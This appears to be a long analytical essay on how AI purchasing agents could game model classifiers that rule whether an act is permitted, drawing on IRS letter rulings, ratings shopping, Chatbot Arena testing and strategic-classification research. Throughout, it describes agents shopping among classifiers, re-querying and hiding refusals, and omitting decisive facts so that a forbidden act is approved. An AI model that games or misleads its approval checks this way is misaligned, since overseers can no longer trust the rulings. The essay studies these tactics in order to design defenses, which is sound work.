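The closest human counterpart to a model classifier is the letter ruling, in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tells a US taxpayer in writing how tax law applies to a transaction. The IRS often does this before the taxpayer carries out the transaction, whereas courts mostly judge conduct after it has happened. Much of the procedure for 2026, published in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), addresses the routes to approval that an AI agent might use.

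An applicant must state all the facts, including the business reasons for the transaction. Under a rule like that, the purchasing agent couldn't leave out the official's message as a detail, because the message is the business reason. The applicant must also disclose whether it, a related party or a predecessor has asked about the same or a similar issue before. The disclosure must cover withdrawn, pending and simultaneous requests, with dates and outcomes.

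The IRS won't rule on hypothetical situations or on alternative versions of a plan, so an applicant can't submit five variants to see which one passes. It also ordinarily won't rule on only part of a larger transaction, though Proskauer's *Back in Business* reports that in May 2026 the IRS again began accepting questions about single "significant issues" in some corporate deals. Regional directors can answer some questions themselves, but not if the taxpayer has sent a similar inquiry to the national office, which limits forum shopping within the agency.

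If the IRS plans to rule against a taxpayer, it tells the taxpayer and allows ten days to withdraw the request. Withdrawing avoids an adverse ruling, but the IRS keeps the papers. It also generally alerts the officials who would audit the taxpayer, unless the taxpayer states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction.

IRS staff help applicants who want to comply by mentioning minor changes that would produce a favorable ruling, though they won't design a materially different transaction. Staff suggest changes to the transaction itself, whereas an agent in adaptive search may change only the description.

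A favorable IRS ruling protects only the transaction that the taxpayer described. Auditors check whether the stated facts were accurate and whether the taxpayer did what it proposed. If the request misstated or omitted controlling facts, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively. If the IRS changes its position, it generally does not apply the change retroactively to a taxpayer who relied on the ruling in good faith. By this standard, approval to drop a supplier for being late would not protect a retailer that dropped the supplier to please an official.

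The taxpayer, not its lawyer, must also declare under penalty of perjury that the request contains all the relevant facts. If the taxpayer is a company, an officer with personal knowledge of the facts must sign. An association could likewise require a named person at the retailer to vouch for what the agent writes. The Bulletin sets out the rules but doesn't report how often applicants leave facts out anyway.

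### What counts as a different classifier

An agent could choose among classifiers run by different institutions, different models, older versions of one model, or the same model under another system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). It could also ask the same classifier again in a fresh session, which would not include the earlier request or ruling.

Product names are a poor guide to how many distinct classifiers are available. A model can behave differently depending on how it is accessed, as DeepSeek's did when Klem and Peters tested it through the API and the chat interface. Separate products can also behave like a single model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated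 connection between the two.

Random assignment could stop an agent from picking its classifier, but only if all queries about the same act go to the classifier the agent first drew. Suppose one of three classifiers always approves a forbidden act and the other two always refuse it. An agent that knows this and can choose its classifier gets approval every time. With one random draw, its chance falls to a third. If every new query brings a new draw, the chance of at least one approval rises to 70% after three queries and 98% after ten.

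### When classifiers share mistakes

How much an agent gains from switching depends on whether the classifiers approve the same forbidden acts. Suppose each classifier wrongly approves a share q of forbidden acts and always gives the same answer about any one act. Let ρ be the correlation between two classifiers' mistakes, so that ρ = 0 if the mistakes are independent and ρ = 1 if they fall on exactly the same acts. The share of forbidden acts that at least one of the two approves is

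q + (1 − ρ)q(1 − q)

The second term is the gain from having another classifier to ask. The table uses q = 10%. With three classifiers, the pairwise correlation isn't enough to calculate the answer, so the middle row assumes that all three give the same result in half of cases and that their results are independent in the other half.

| Correlation ρ | At least one of two approves | At least one of three approves | All three approve |
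|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 19% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When classifiers share mistakes, an agent gains less by asking several of them, but requiring approval from all of them also becomes a weaker defense. If the association required approval from all three classifiers, it would let through one forbidden act in a thousand with independent mistakes, and one in ten with fully shared mistakes, the same as with a single classifier. Requiring all three also blocks honest agents more often. If each classifier wrongly refuses 10% of permitted acts and those mistakes are independent, the panel refuses 27% of permitted acts.

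In a study of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

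These percentages can't replace ρ. Two classifiers that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same act. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement on wrong answers also depends on how tempting the wrong options are.

The résumé test in the same study by Kim and colleagues is closer to a classifier's ruling. Twenty models rated how well applicants fit jobs, and the researchers compared those ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This figure is probably an overestimate, because any mistake in the human ratings would show up as an error in every model.

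The researchers then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, so an applicant to one employer had a 25% chance of an interview. If 20 employers judged independently, 99.7% of applicants would get at least one interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 80% did. The models' shared judgments reduced the benefit of applying widely, but it still more than tripled an applicant's chances compared with applying to one employer. The comparison with classifier rulings is loose, because each employer had to accept a quarter of applicants, while a classifier can refuse everyone. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

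Newer results on legal questions show the same mixture of shared errors and disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about 14% of questions, the vote was wrong but some model was right, and anyone could have gotten either answer by choosing which model to ask.

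Switching classifiers may help an agent most in close cases, since the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test were mostly unstable on different questions from one another. In clear cases, if one good model has refused the agent, another will more often refuse it too.

### What the choice gives away

If an agent can choose its classifier, the choice may be evidence about the act being judged. The best data on this come from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 70,000 job applicants were interviewed by a person, an AI voice agent, or whichever of the two they preferred. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores picked it more often.

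Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of applicants' behavior that Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from these data. In this model, if employers ignore the choice, applicants exploit it, and employers hire more people, including more poor matches. If employers treat the choice as information and applicants don't realise it, hiring becomes more accurate and weaker applicants lose out. When both sides understand what the choice reveals, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, while weaker applicants still do worse than under random assignment. The experiment did not observe these outcomes directly.

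The same reasoning carries over to rulings. Suppose 10% of queries concern forbidden acts, and one classifier has a reputation for leniency. Agents with forbidden plans choose it 80% of the time, and honest agents, who may like its speed or price, choose it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a query to the lenient classifier concerns a forbidden act is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

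In this example, about 3% of queries to the stricter classifiers come from agents with forbidden plans, compared with 23% of queries to the lenient one. Other members of the association would therefore have reason to look harder at an approval from the lenient classifier, but not to assume guilt, because most agents that ask it are honest. Once members start doing this, some agents with forbidden plans will move to stricter classifiers to look respectable, and the choice of classifier will become a weaker signal. It is no signal at all if the agent had only one classifier to ask, so members need to know which classifiers were available.

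### Where the comparison with courts fails

Legal remedies work partly because seeking a ruling is slow and expensive. The standard fee for an IRS letter ruling is $43,700, reduced to $9,775 or $3,450 for taxpayers with lower incomes, and the IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average. Few taxpayers would repeat that process many times to find a friendlier official, but an agent can send one description to three classifiers in seconds.

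Courts also rely on the defendant to ask for a case to be moved, point out that the plaintiff has sued before, and object when an old claim comes back. The supplier can't do any of this, because it doesn't know that the retailer has asked for a ruling. Letter rulings have no opposing party either, but the IRS can make up for that by auditing the taxpayer. An association that copied the IRS's disclosure rules but couldn't inspect the retailer's files would be relying on the agent's honesty.

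When courts disagree, a higher court can settle the law for all of them, but classifiers run by separate institutions have no equivalent. The retailer could get a ruling of "permitted" from one classifier while the supplier, giving its own account, got "forbidden" from another. Members would then lack the single recognised authority that Hadfield and Weingast's model requires.

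## What an approval proves when refusals are hidden

Even if every member of the association accepts the same classifier, an approval can mislead the people who see it. Suppose the retailer shows its "permitted" ruling to a wholesaler that is deciding whether to sign a contract. The wholesaler refuses to deal with firms that give in to political pressure. It sees one approval and can't tell how many refusals the retailer received first.

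### The same approval after one query and after twenty

Suppose 10% of the acts that agents submit are forbidden, and the classifier approves 95% of permitted acts and 5% of forbidden ones. If every agent asks once, the chance that an approved act is forbidden is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

Now let every agent ask up to 20 times and show only an approval. If the queries are independent and every forbidden act has the same 5% approval rate, 64.2% of forbidden acts get at least one approval, as do practically all permitted ones. The chance that an approved act is forbidden becomes

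(0.1 × 0.642) / (0.1 × 0.642 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 6.7%

This is 11 times the risk after a single query, and not far below the 10% the wholesaler would have assumed without a ruling.

The risk that an approved act is forbidden depends heavily on the independence assumption. If approval rates vary between acts as in the Beta example, where 20 queries get only 23% of forbidden acts through, the risk is about 2.5%. Revising the description raises the risk. If every agent with a forbidden plan eventually found wording that passed, while honest agents asked only once, 10.5% of approved acts would be forbidden, slightly above the rate among all proposed acts.

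Seeing the refusals would help the wholesaler much more than guessing at them. The table uses the original assumptions.

| What the wholesaler knows | Chance that the act is forbidden |
|---|---|
| No ruling | 10% |
| Approved on the only query | 0.6% |
| Approved at least once in up to 5 queries | 2.5% |
| Approved at least once in up to 20 queries | 6.7% |
| One approval and one refusal | 10% |
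| One approval and two refusals | 68% |

In this example, an approval and a refusal are equally strong evidence, so one approval and one refusal cancel out. A second refusal makes it more likely than not that the act is forbidden. An agent with a forbidden plan therefore has good reason to hide its refusals.

### How much evidence to demand

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an agent who runs tests in private and shows a decision maker only the results it chooses. The paper introduces the model with the example of a girl who wants to go to a party and tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. This is true, but her parents may suspect that she asked several other friends too.

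In the model, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right decision. Each test lowers the agent's payoff by c and points to the right decision with a fixed probability above one half. The agent gains U from a "yes" whether or not it is right. It can hide results but can't invent them. It also can't prove that it never ran a particular test. The decision maker responds with a standard of evidence, n*, and says "yes" only if the agent shows at least n* favorable results.

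A high standard can work because failed tests discourage the agent. Favorable results are rarer when "no" is the right decision, so the agent usually becomes pessimistic and stops testing before it reaches n*. Reaching n* is therefore evidence that "yes" is the right decision. The standard has to rise with the agent's stakes and fall with the cost of a test, so the same results can be persuasive from one agent and worthless from another. In some equilibria no results are persuasive, because the decision maker assumes that every favorable result comes with a hidden unfavorable one, and the agent then has no reason to run any tests.

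A simpler version, in which agents know whether their acts are forbidden, shows how many approvals the wholesaler might have to demand. With the approval rates above, an agent needs 20 queries on average for each approval of a forbidden act, but only slightly more than one for each approval of a permitted act. Suppose the wholesaler's contract is worth $1,000 to the retailer and a query costs $1. If the wholesaler demanded more than 50 approvals, getting them for a forbidden act would cost more than the contract is worth. If a query cost a tenth of a cent, the wholesaler would have to demand more than 50,000. An honest agent would pay a little over $50 in either case.

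Nobody wants to examine 50,000 rulings. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that when an agent can present only a limited number of results, it cannot persuade anyone if the stakes are high enough or tests are easy enough to run. Queries to a model classifier are easy to run, so an association should expect to be close to this case. More approvals also help only if each one is new evidence. If a classifier has misunderstood the rule, its repeated approvals add nothing to the first.

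Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study tests whose results everyone can see, as when a drug company has to persuade a regulator. The company pays for the research and benefits from approval whether or not the drug is good. The regulator gains v_G from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one, which the model writes as a negative payoff v_B. It is indifferent when its belief q that the drug is good satisfies

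q · v_G + (1 − q) · v_B = 0

If the wholesaler gains $1,000 by dealing with a compliant retailer and loses $20,000 by dealing with a noncompliant one, q is 20/21. The wholesaler should sign only if the chance that the act is forbidden is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The amount of evidence the regulator gets depends on the procedure. If the company may apply only once, it stops its research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough to make the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting. If the regulator can keep asking for more, it holds out for stronger evidence because the company pays for the research. Companies then abandon research sooner after bad results. A regulator that commits to a standard in advance does best with one between these two levels. Both the regulator and the company prefer this to a procedure in which the regulator can always ask for more.

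Henry and Ottaviani also note that the outcome is the same if only the company sees the results, provided that it can prove what it found and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. For an agent that queries a classifier, the nearest equivalent to the length of the research would be the number of queries.

Hiding test results can leave the decision maker better informed. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the agent can design each test as well as hide its result. Private testing makes persuasion less likely than public testing does, but gives the decision maker better information. An agent facing a suspicious audience has a reason to run a more demanding test. The purchasing agent can't run one if it can only get a "permitted" from a fixed classifier.

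### The best of several ratings

In ratings shopping, a bond seller asks several credit-rating agencies for a rating and publishes only the best one. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled the practice in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Each agency in their model gives an unbiased estimate, but the published ratings are too high because the seller chooses which ones to publish. Sellers gain little when an asset is simple, because the agencies mostly agree, and more when it is complex, because the ratings differ. Adding agencies makes the problem worse. AI agents have the same incentive to shop for rulings in close cases, where rulings vary most.

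When rating errors are normally distributed, the best of two independent ratings of the same thing is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. A buyer who knows the number of ratings and the size of the errors can subtract this inflation. The corrected best of ten is still off by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is better than a single rating (1.0) but worse than the average of all ten (0.3).

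Buyers who don't know how many ratings a seller collected can't make this correction. If they assume ten, they mark down a seller that collected only one by 1.54 standard deviations, even though it had no other ratings to choose from, so it might as well collect ten. With yes-or-no rulings, even knowing the number of queries doesn't restore the information lost by asking repeatedly. The 6.7% figure already takes the 20 queries into account, and the wholesaler can't improve on it without more information.

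Buyers may also fail to discount an approval when they should. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played researchers, who could manipulate which sample they used, and evaluators, who decided whether to approve. The researchers behaved as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, being able to manipulate the sample should sometimes hurt researchers because it makes evaluators more suspicious, but in the experiment it always helped them.

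### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have been able to do something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

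The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. They also ran a small test on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

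LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assume between versions, and that they chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the site.

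Much of the disagreement arises because a best-of-N score combines luck with real differences between versions. The margins on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, and if these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by chance. More votes would reduce this gain. Real differences between versions could produce much larger gains. LMArena regards those gains as legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that a version can suit this site's voters without being better elsewhere.

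Llama 4 also shows that a score may belong to a different product. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). A member shown the retailer's approval has a similar problem if the approved description leaves out the official.

Under its policy, now titled *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions and gives the results only to them. If a developer then releases one of these versions, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

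New votes remove the effect of luck because the developer can't select them. The wholesaler could do the same by submitting the approved description to the classifier itself, just once. Under the independence assumption, only 5% of the forbidden acts that had slipped through would pass again, and the risk after a second approval would be about 0.4%. The check would also wrongly turn away 5% of honest retailers, and it would catch only lucky rulings. If the purchasing agent got its approval by leaving the official out of the description, the same description would probably pass again.

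### When approvals stop counting

The wholesaler signs only if the chance that a retailer plans something forbidden is below its 4.8% cutoff. After an approval on a single query, that chance is 0.6%, so the wholesaler would sign. If it believes that agents ask 20 times and hide the refusals, the chance rises to 6.7%, and it would turn away every retailer with an approval, although about 93% of them plan nothing forbidden. An honest retailer that asked only once would lose the contract too, because it can show its ruling but can't prove that there were no others.

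Members that make different guesses about how many refusals were hidden will act differently. A member that assumes five queries puts the risk at 2.5% and keeps trading, while one that assumes 20 queries stops trading. Each member then has to guess how the others will interpret a "permitted" ruling, which is the problem that Hadfield and Weingast's public label was meant to solve.

The association could respond by telling members to honor every approval, regardless of earlier refusals. This would restore a common label and protect honest agents, but it would also protect the 64% of forbidden acts that were approved within 20 tries. Members that kept seeing approved retailers give in to officials would have less and less reason to join the association's boycotts.

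### Registering queries in advance

Companies can preregister a clinical trial by entering its plan in a public database before they know the outcome, so that others can see if a result is missing. Before querying a classifier, an agent could likewise register the act, how it will describe it and how many times it will ask, and agree to publish every ruling.

Registration would let honest agents prove more than they could with a single approval. If an agent registers three queries and accepts the majority ruling, then under the independence assumption a permitted act is approved 99.3% of the time, and fewer than 0.1% of approved acts are forbidden. The agent still asks more than once, but the wholesaler knows how many times it asked and what each answer was.

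Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for the leaderboard. It would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena already finishes every test it starts on a publicly available model and publishes the score. That rule doesn't cover unreleased versions, which are the ones developers choose among.

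Registration can also reduce the evidence available. Herresthal (2020) points out that drug companies that can no longer hide bad trials may run fewer trials, which could leave the regulator with weaker evidence. An honest agent might similarly avoid asking about a doubtful plan if a mistaken refusal would stay on its public record. It could then drop a permitted plan or go ahead with a forbidden one without advice. The association could limit this by letting agents ask what the rule means without registering, as long as the answers don't count as approvals.

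A more serious weakness is that queries are easier to hide than trials. A clinical trial needs patients and doctors, so a company would struggle to run one in secret. The purchasing agent could revise its draft privately on another model, which Baumann and colleagues' results suggest would work, and register only the final version. The register would then show one query and one approval, as it would for an honest retailer.

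## Checking and rewriting the agent's description

A register of queries can show how many times the retailer asked, but not whether its description was true. To rule on what the retailer is actually doing, the association has to check the description, have someone other than the agent write part of it, or penalize misleading descriptions.

### When descriptions cost nothing

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to select pupils. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer predict much.

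In their model, the decision-maker first publishes a classifier f. An agent with true features x then reports x′, which may differ from x, and chooses the report that maximizes

G · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "forbidden", G is the value of approval to the agent, and c(x, x′) is the cost of reporting x′ when the truth is x. If a truthful report has no cost, an agent whose truthful report would be forbidden switches to a permitted one only when the cost of switching is less than G. The decision-maker expects this and looks for the f that gives the most correct rulings after agents have switched.

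Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to each of two retailers. One is dropping its supplier over late deliveries, and the other is doing so to please the official. If the classifier approves the sentence about late deliveries, and writing that sentence costs nothing, both retailers send it and both get approval. No other choice of f would separate them, because when every description is free, every agent sends one that passes if any does, and otherwise the classifier refuses everyone. If 10% of acts are forbidden, the best such classifier approves everything and is right 90% of the time, but the wholesaler learns nothing from its rulings.

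*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the game to classifiers that approve each description with some probability, as a language model does. Randomness doesn't help if agents can send any description without effort or penalty, because every agent then sends the one with the highest approval rate.

This worst case assumes that every agent knows which description passes and will send it even if it is misleading. Some agents won't send a misleading description, which is equivalent to a high c in the model. Hiding f from agents may offer less protection. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, such as loans and hiring, and had three OpenAI models advise them on what to change. The models never saw the decision rule, yet in most settings their advice raised scores about as much as the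 theory predicts for applicants who know it. The advice was about things like education and credit lines, not wording, so the result shows only that models can guess what a decision-maker rewards.

A ruling can therefore separate the two retailers reliably only if it depends on something that would cost the dishonest one more than $1,000 to fake. In Hardt and colleagues' test on spam reviews, a spammer could remove a malware link from a message, but the message would then lose its purpose. An association could look for similar ties between a description and the conduct. For example, it could approve the plan on condition that the retailer applies the same lateness standard to all its suppliers. If four others have been equally late and replacing each would cost $400, using lateness as a pretext would cost the dishonest retailer $1,600. A retailer that really drops late suppliers would replace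 those four anyway.

Some changes after a refusal are legitimate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming from improvement. A retailer that keeps the supplier after a ruling of "forbidden" has improved its conduct, while one that only rewords the sentence has gamed the classifier. A good check makes gaming harder without discouraging improvement.

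### Records and the supplier's account

The association could take facts from transaction records instead of the agent's prose. If the agent writes "one late order after another" but delivery records show 3 late orders out of 40, the exaggeration no longer matters. A program should do the counting, because the judges in *Gaming the Judge* often accepted an agent's false claims despite being shown evidence that contradicted them.

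The reliability of a record depends on who keeps it. The retailer could alter its own files more easily than a delivery company's. It could also submit only the records that help it, so the association would do better to fetch the records of every order from every supplier over a fixed period.

In the running example, however, the late deliveries are real. Records would confirm them but not show why the retailer acted. Comparing suppliers can help explain that. If the retailer kept nine others that were just as late, lateness probably wasn't the whole reason, though the retailer might have kept them for their price or quality. If the official made the request by telephone, there may be no record of it.

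Stricter proof requirements also burden honest agents. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter decision rules adopted to counter gaming benefit the institution but harm the people it judges. The paper measures this harm by the social burden, the least effort a qualified person must make to be accepted. A large retailer may connect its order system to the association's API in a day, while a small shop with paper invoices might give up on a plan that the rules permit.

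Hearing from the supplier would bring in facts the agent has reason to leave out. But the supplier may not know that the official wrote to the retailer, and it can make false claims as easily as the agent can. If the classifier refused every plan in which a supplier alleged political pressure, any supplier about to lose a customer would allege it.

The supplier's account is therefore most useful as a reason for the association to ask for the retailer's correspondence with the official, which is better evidence than either side's story. But a hearing takes time and warns the supplier, before the retailer has decided anything, that it may lose the contract. An association with thousands of suppliers could hold hearings only for close or important cases.

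### Removing the agent's arguments

Another defense is to delete the agent's justification before the classifier reads the query. This would have prevented the false approvals in *Gaming the Judge* that came from invented commentary, because the judges would have seen only the actions and the web pages. Deleting the justification works there because the pages show whether the agent completed its task.

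The association's rule depends on the retailer's motive, and dropping a supplier looks the same whatever the motive. If the association deletes the stated reason, the classifier has no basis for a ruling. The association could instead delete only the pleading, such as "Surely we may?", and keep the reason as a claim to check. Even this may hurt an honest agent whose case is unusual. For example, if the official was passing on a safety warning, the software that removes pleading might also remove the agent's explanation of why the request wasn't political pressure.

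The association could also have a model rewrite the whole description as a neutral account in the third person. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, measured how much such an account changes a model's judgment. They asked models twice about each quarrel in posts from the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT uses, once in the writer's words and once in a neutral third-person version. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the writer more after reading the neutral version, 0 if it blamed the writer less, and 0.5 if there was no difference.

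GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so writing in the first person did not help the writer. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, which means the share of cases in which the neutral version brought more blame was 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it brought less.

These results look better than those of Klem and Peters, whose models sometimes cleared both sides of a quarrel. The studies used different models, but they also made different comparisons. The other side's version of a quarrel can change the facts, while a neutral rewrite of one person's post contains only the facts that person gave. If that explains the gap, people who tell their own story to a current model benefit mostly from choosing the facts, which rewriting can't undo. Isley and colleagues tested only moral advice and warn that their results don't show that these models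 are independent of users in general.

They also found a risk in asking for courteous answers. When they told Sonnet 5 to engage more with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The score was 0.48 when the model gave its judgment first and then revised the tone. An association that wants polite refusals should therefore have the classifier rule before it writes the explanation.

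Penalizing slanted language would be riskier than rewriting it. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models writers who face a penalty if a detector flags their text as machine-written. Even when the feature that the detector looks for makes a text worse, the penalty can lead some writers to produce lower-quality texts, because they avoid using a model where it would have helped. This result is theoretical and concerns a different kind of detector, but an honest agent trying to avoid a penalty for sounding partisan might likewise cut details that the classifier needs.

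### Training the classifier to ignore wording

A developer can also train the classifier to give the same ruling whatever the wording, instead of rewriting each query. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. Both pair a clean prompt with a "wrapped" version that adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.

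In bias-augmented consistency training, the developer trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean prompt. Activation consistency training instead adjusts the model until its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on the wrapped prompt are close to those on the clean prompt. The researchers compared activations only over the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

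The researchers trained four of Google's open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions where the user favored a wrong answer, then tested them on other exam questions where the user did the same. Both training methods made the models less likely to adopt the user's answer, by similar amounts. Answer-based training didn't lower accuracy on ordinary questions, and it also worked better against attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

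The model produces its own training data, so a developer can regenerate them when an institution changes its rules. Models trained on stored answers from an older model did worse on ordinary questions, and none of them resisted the user's suggestion better.

Consistency training can't correct a bad ruling, because a model that answers the clean prompt wrongly learns to repeat the mistake in every wording. A preliminary test on the smallest model also suggests that matching the internal state has limits. To simulate perfect training, the researchers overwrote the model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the cue while it wrote its answer.

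The evidence is also narrow. The cue in the sycophancy test was a stated preference on a multiple-choice question, and flattering accounts of business decisions vary much more than that. Gemini also ran with its extended reasoning turned off.

Someone must also decide which differences between two prompts are irrelevant. An association would want the classifier to ignore "our stores depend on goodwill in the town" but not "an official has asked us to look elsewhere". If someone labeled both as irrelevant in the training pairs, the classifier would learn to ignore the fact that the rule depends on. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues trained models to resist pressure, some became worse at using good evidence.

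### Requiring every rewrite to pass

An institution can also use rewriting to test whether an approval depends on the agent's choice of words. Suppose the association's own model rewrites each description k times, and the association approves the act only if the classifier approves every version. If each version passes independently with probability r, the association approves the act with probability r^k.

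| Rewrites (k) | Forbidden act with r = 0.05: wrongly approved | Forbidden act with r = 0.6: wrongly approved | Permitted act with r = 0.95: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | Under 0.001% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 0.6% | 40% |

This rule is far better than a majority vote of five at stopping forbidden acts that the classifier tends to approve, but it also refuses honest agents much more often. With five rewrites, it would refuse 23% of permitted acts with r = 0.95, while a five-vote majority would refuse 0.1%. The rule also doesn't stop an agent from trying again. With five rewrites per attempt, an agent that made 20 attempts would have about an 80% chance of getting an act with r = 0.6 approved.

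Rewriting introduces its own mistakes. In one part of Isley and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote people's verdicts on quarrels in a more considerate tone and preserved the verdict 97.9% of the time. If a model altered the substance of agents' descriptions at the same 2.1% rate, about one in ten sets of five rewrites would contain an altered version, and a single altered version could cause an honest agent to be denied approval.

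The rule's greatest weakness is that the rewrites repeat any errors or omissions in the original. Suppose the classifier wrongly approves 5% of forbidden acts, and 3% of forbidden acts pass in any wording because their descriptions omit the decisive fact. More rewrites would then lower wrong approvals to 3% at best, while wrong refusals kept rising. The 3% would probably grow too, because the rule blocks lucky wording but not omission, which would give an agent with a forbidden plan more reason to leave out the official.

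A classifier that treated late deliveries as a valid excuse for giving in to political pressure would also approve every version, even if they all mentioned the official.

### A second chance for résumés

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rewriting to help qualified job applicants who have had less help with their writing. Some applicants can polish their résumés with a better language model than others, and the paper's "two-ticket" scheme reduces that advantage in four steps.

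1. The employer chooses a scoring program, a pass mark and a language model of its own.
2. Each applicant submits either the original résumé or a version that their own model has rewritten, whichever will score higher.
3. The employer's model rewrites the submission.
4. The employer scores both versions and accepts the applicant if either reaches the pass mark.

Suppose a qualified applicant's original résumé would fail, but a premium model's rewrite would pass 60% of the time and a free model's 20%. The premium model gives its user a 40-point advantage. Now suppose the employer also writes its own version, which passes 50% of the time independently of the applicant's, and a pass on either version is enough. The chances rise to 80% and 60%, and the advantage falls to 20 points.

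Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens this gap for any résumé, as long as the employer's best pass mark stays the same. They assume that the employer wants to accept as many qualified applicants as possible while accepting no unqualified ones. Under that condition, a second version can only help qualified applicants, so the employer accepts at least as many of them from each group as before.

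The best pass mark stays the same if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use. A stronger model might lift unqualified résumés above the old mark, forcing the employer to raise it.

The researchers tested the scheme on 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, using a program that scores résumés by their word similarity to a job advertisement. The employer and half the applicants could use GPT-4o. When the other applicants had no model, the scheme raised the share of qualified designers accepted from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between those with and without GPT-4o from 27 percentage points to 1. For project managers, the share rose from 11% to 14% and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the other applicants had GPT-4o-mini, which is nearly as good, the gap hardly changed. The employer accepted a few unqualified applicants, so the experiment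 only approximates the theorem's condition.

The scheme doesn't work for permissions because it requires that there be no false positives, and that condition fails here. A selective description can make a forbidden plan read exactly like a permitted one, so any pass mark that rejects the forbidden plan also rejects the permitted one. A second chance therefore helps forbidden plans too. If errors on the two versions are independent, accepting a plan when either version passes cuts wrong refusals from 5% to 0.25% but raises wrong approvals from 5% to 9.75%.

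Cohen and colleagues also assume that rewriting changes a résumé's style but not the applicant's qualifications, since employers may blacklist people who lie. The purchasing agent, however, changes the substance of its description when it omits the official. An association could still rewrite descriptions, as the employer does with résumés, to help honest agents that write badly. If it ruled only on its own version of each description, those agents would get the same help with style as everyone else, and no agent would get a second chance.

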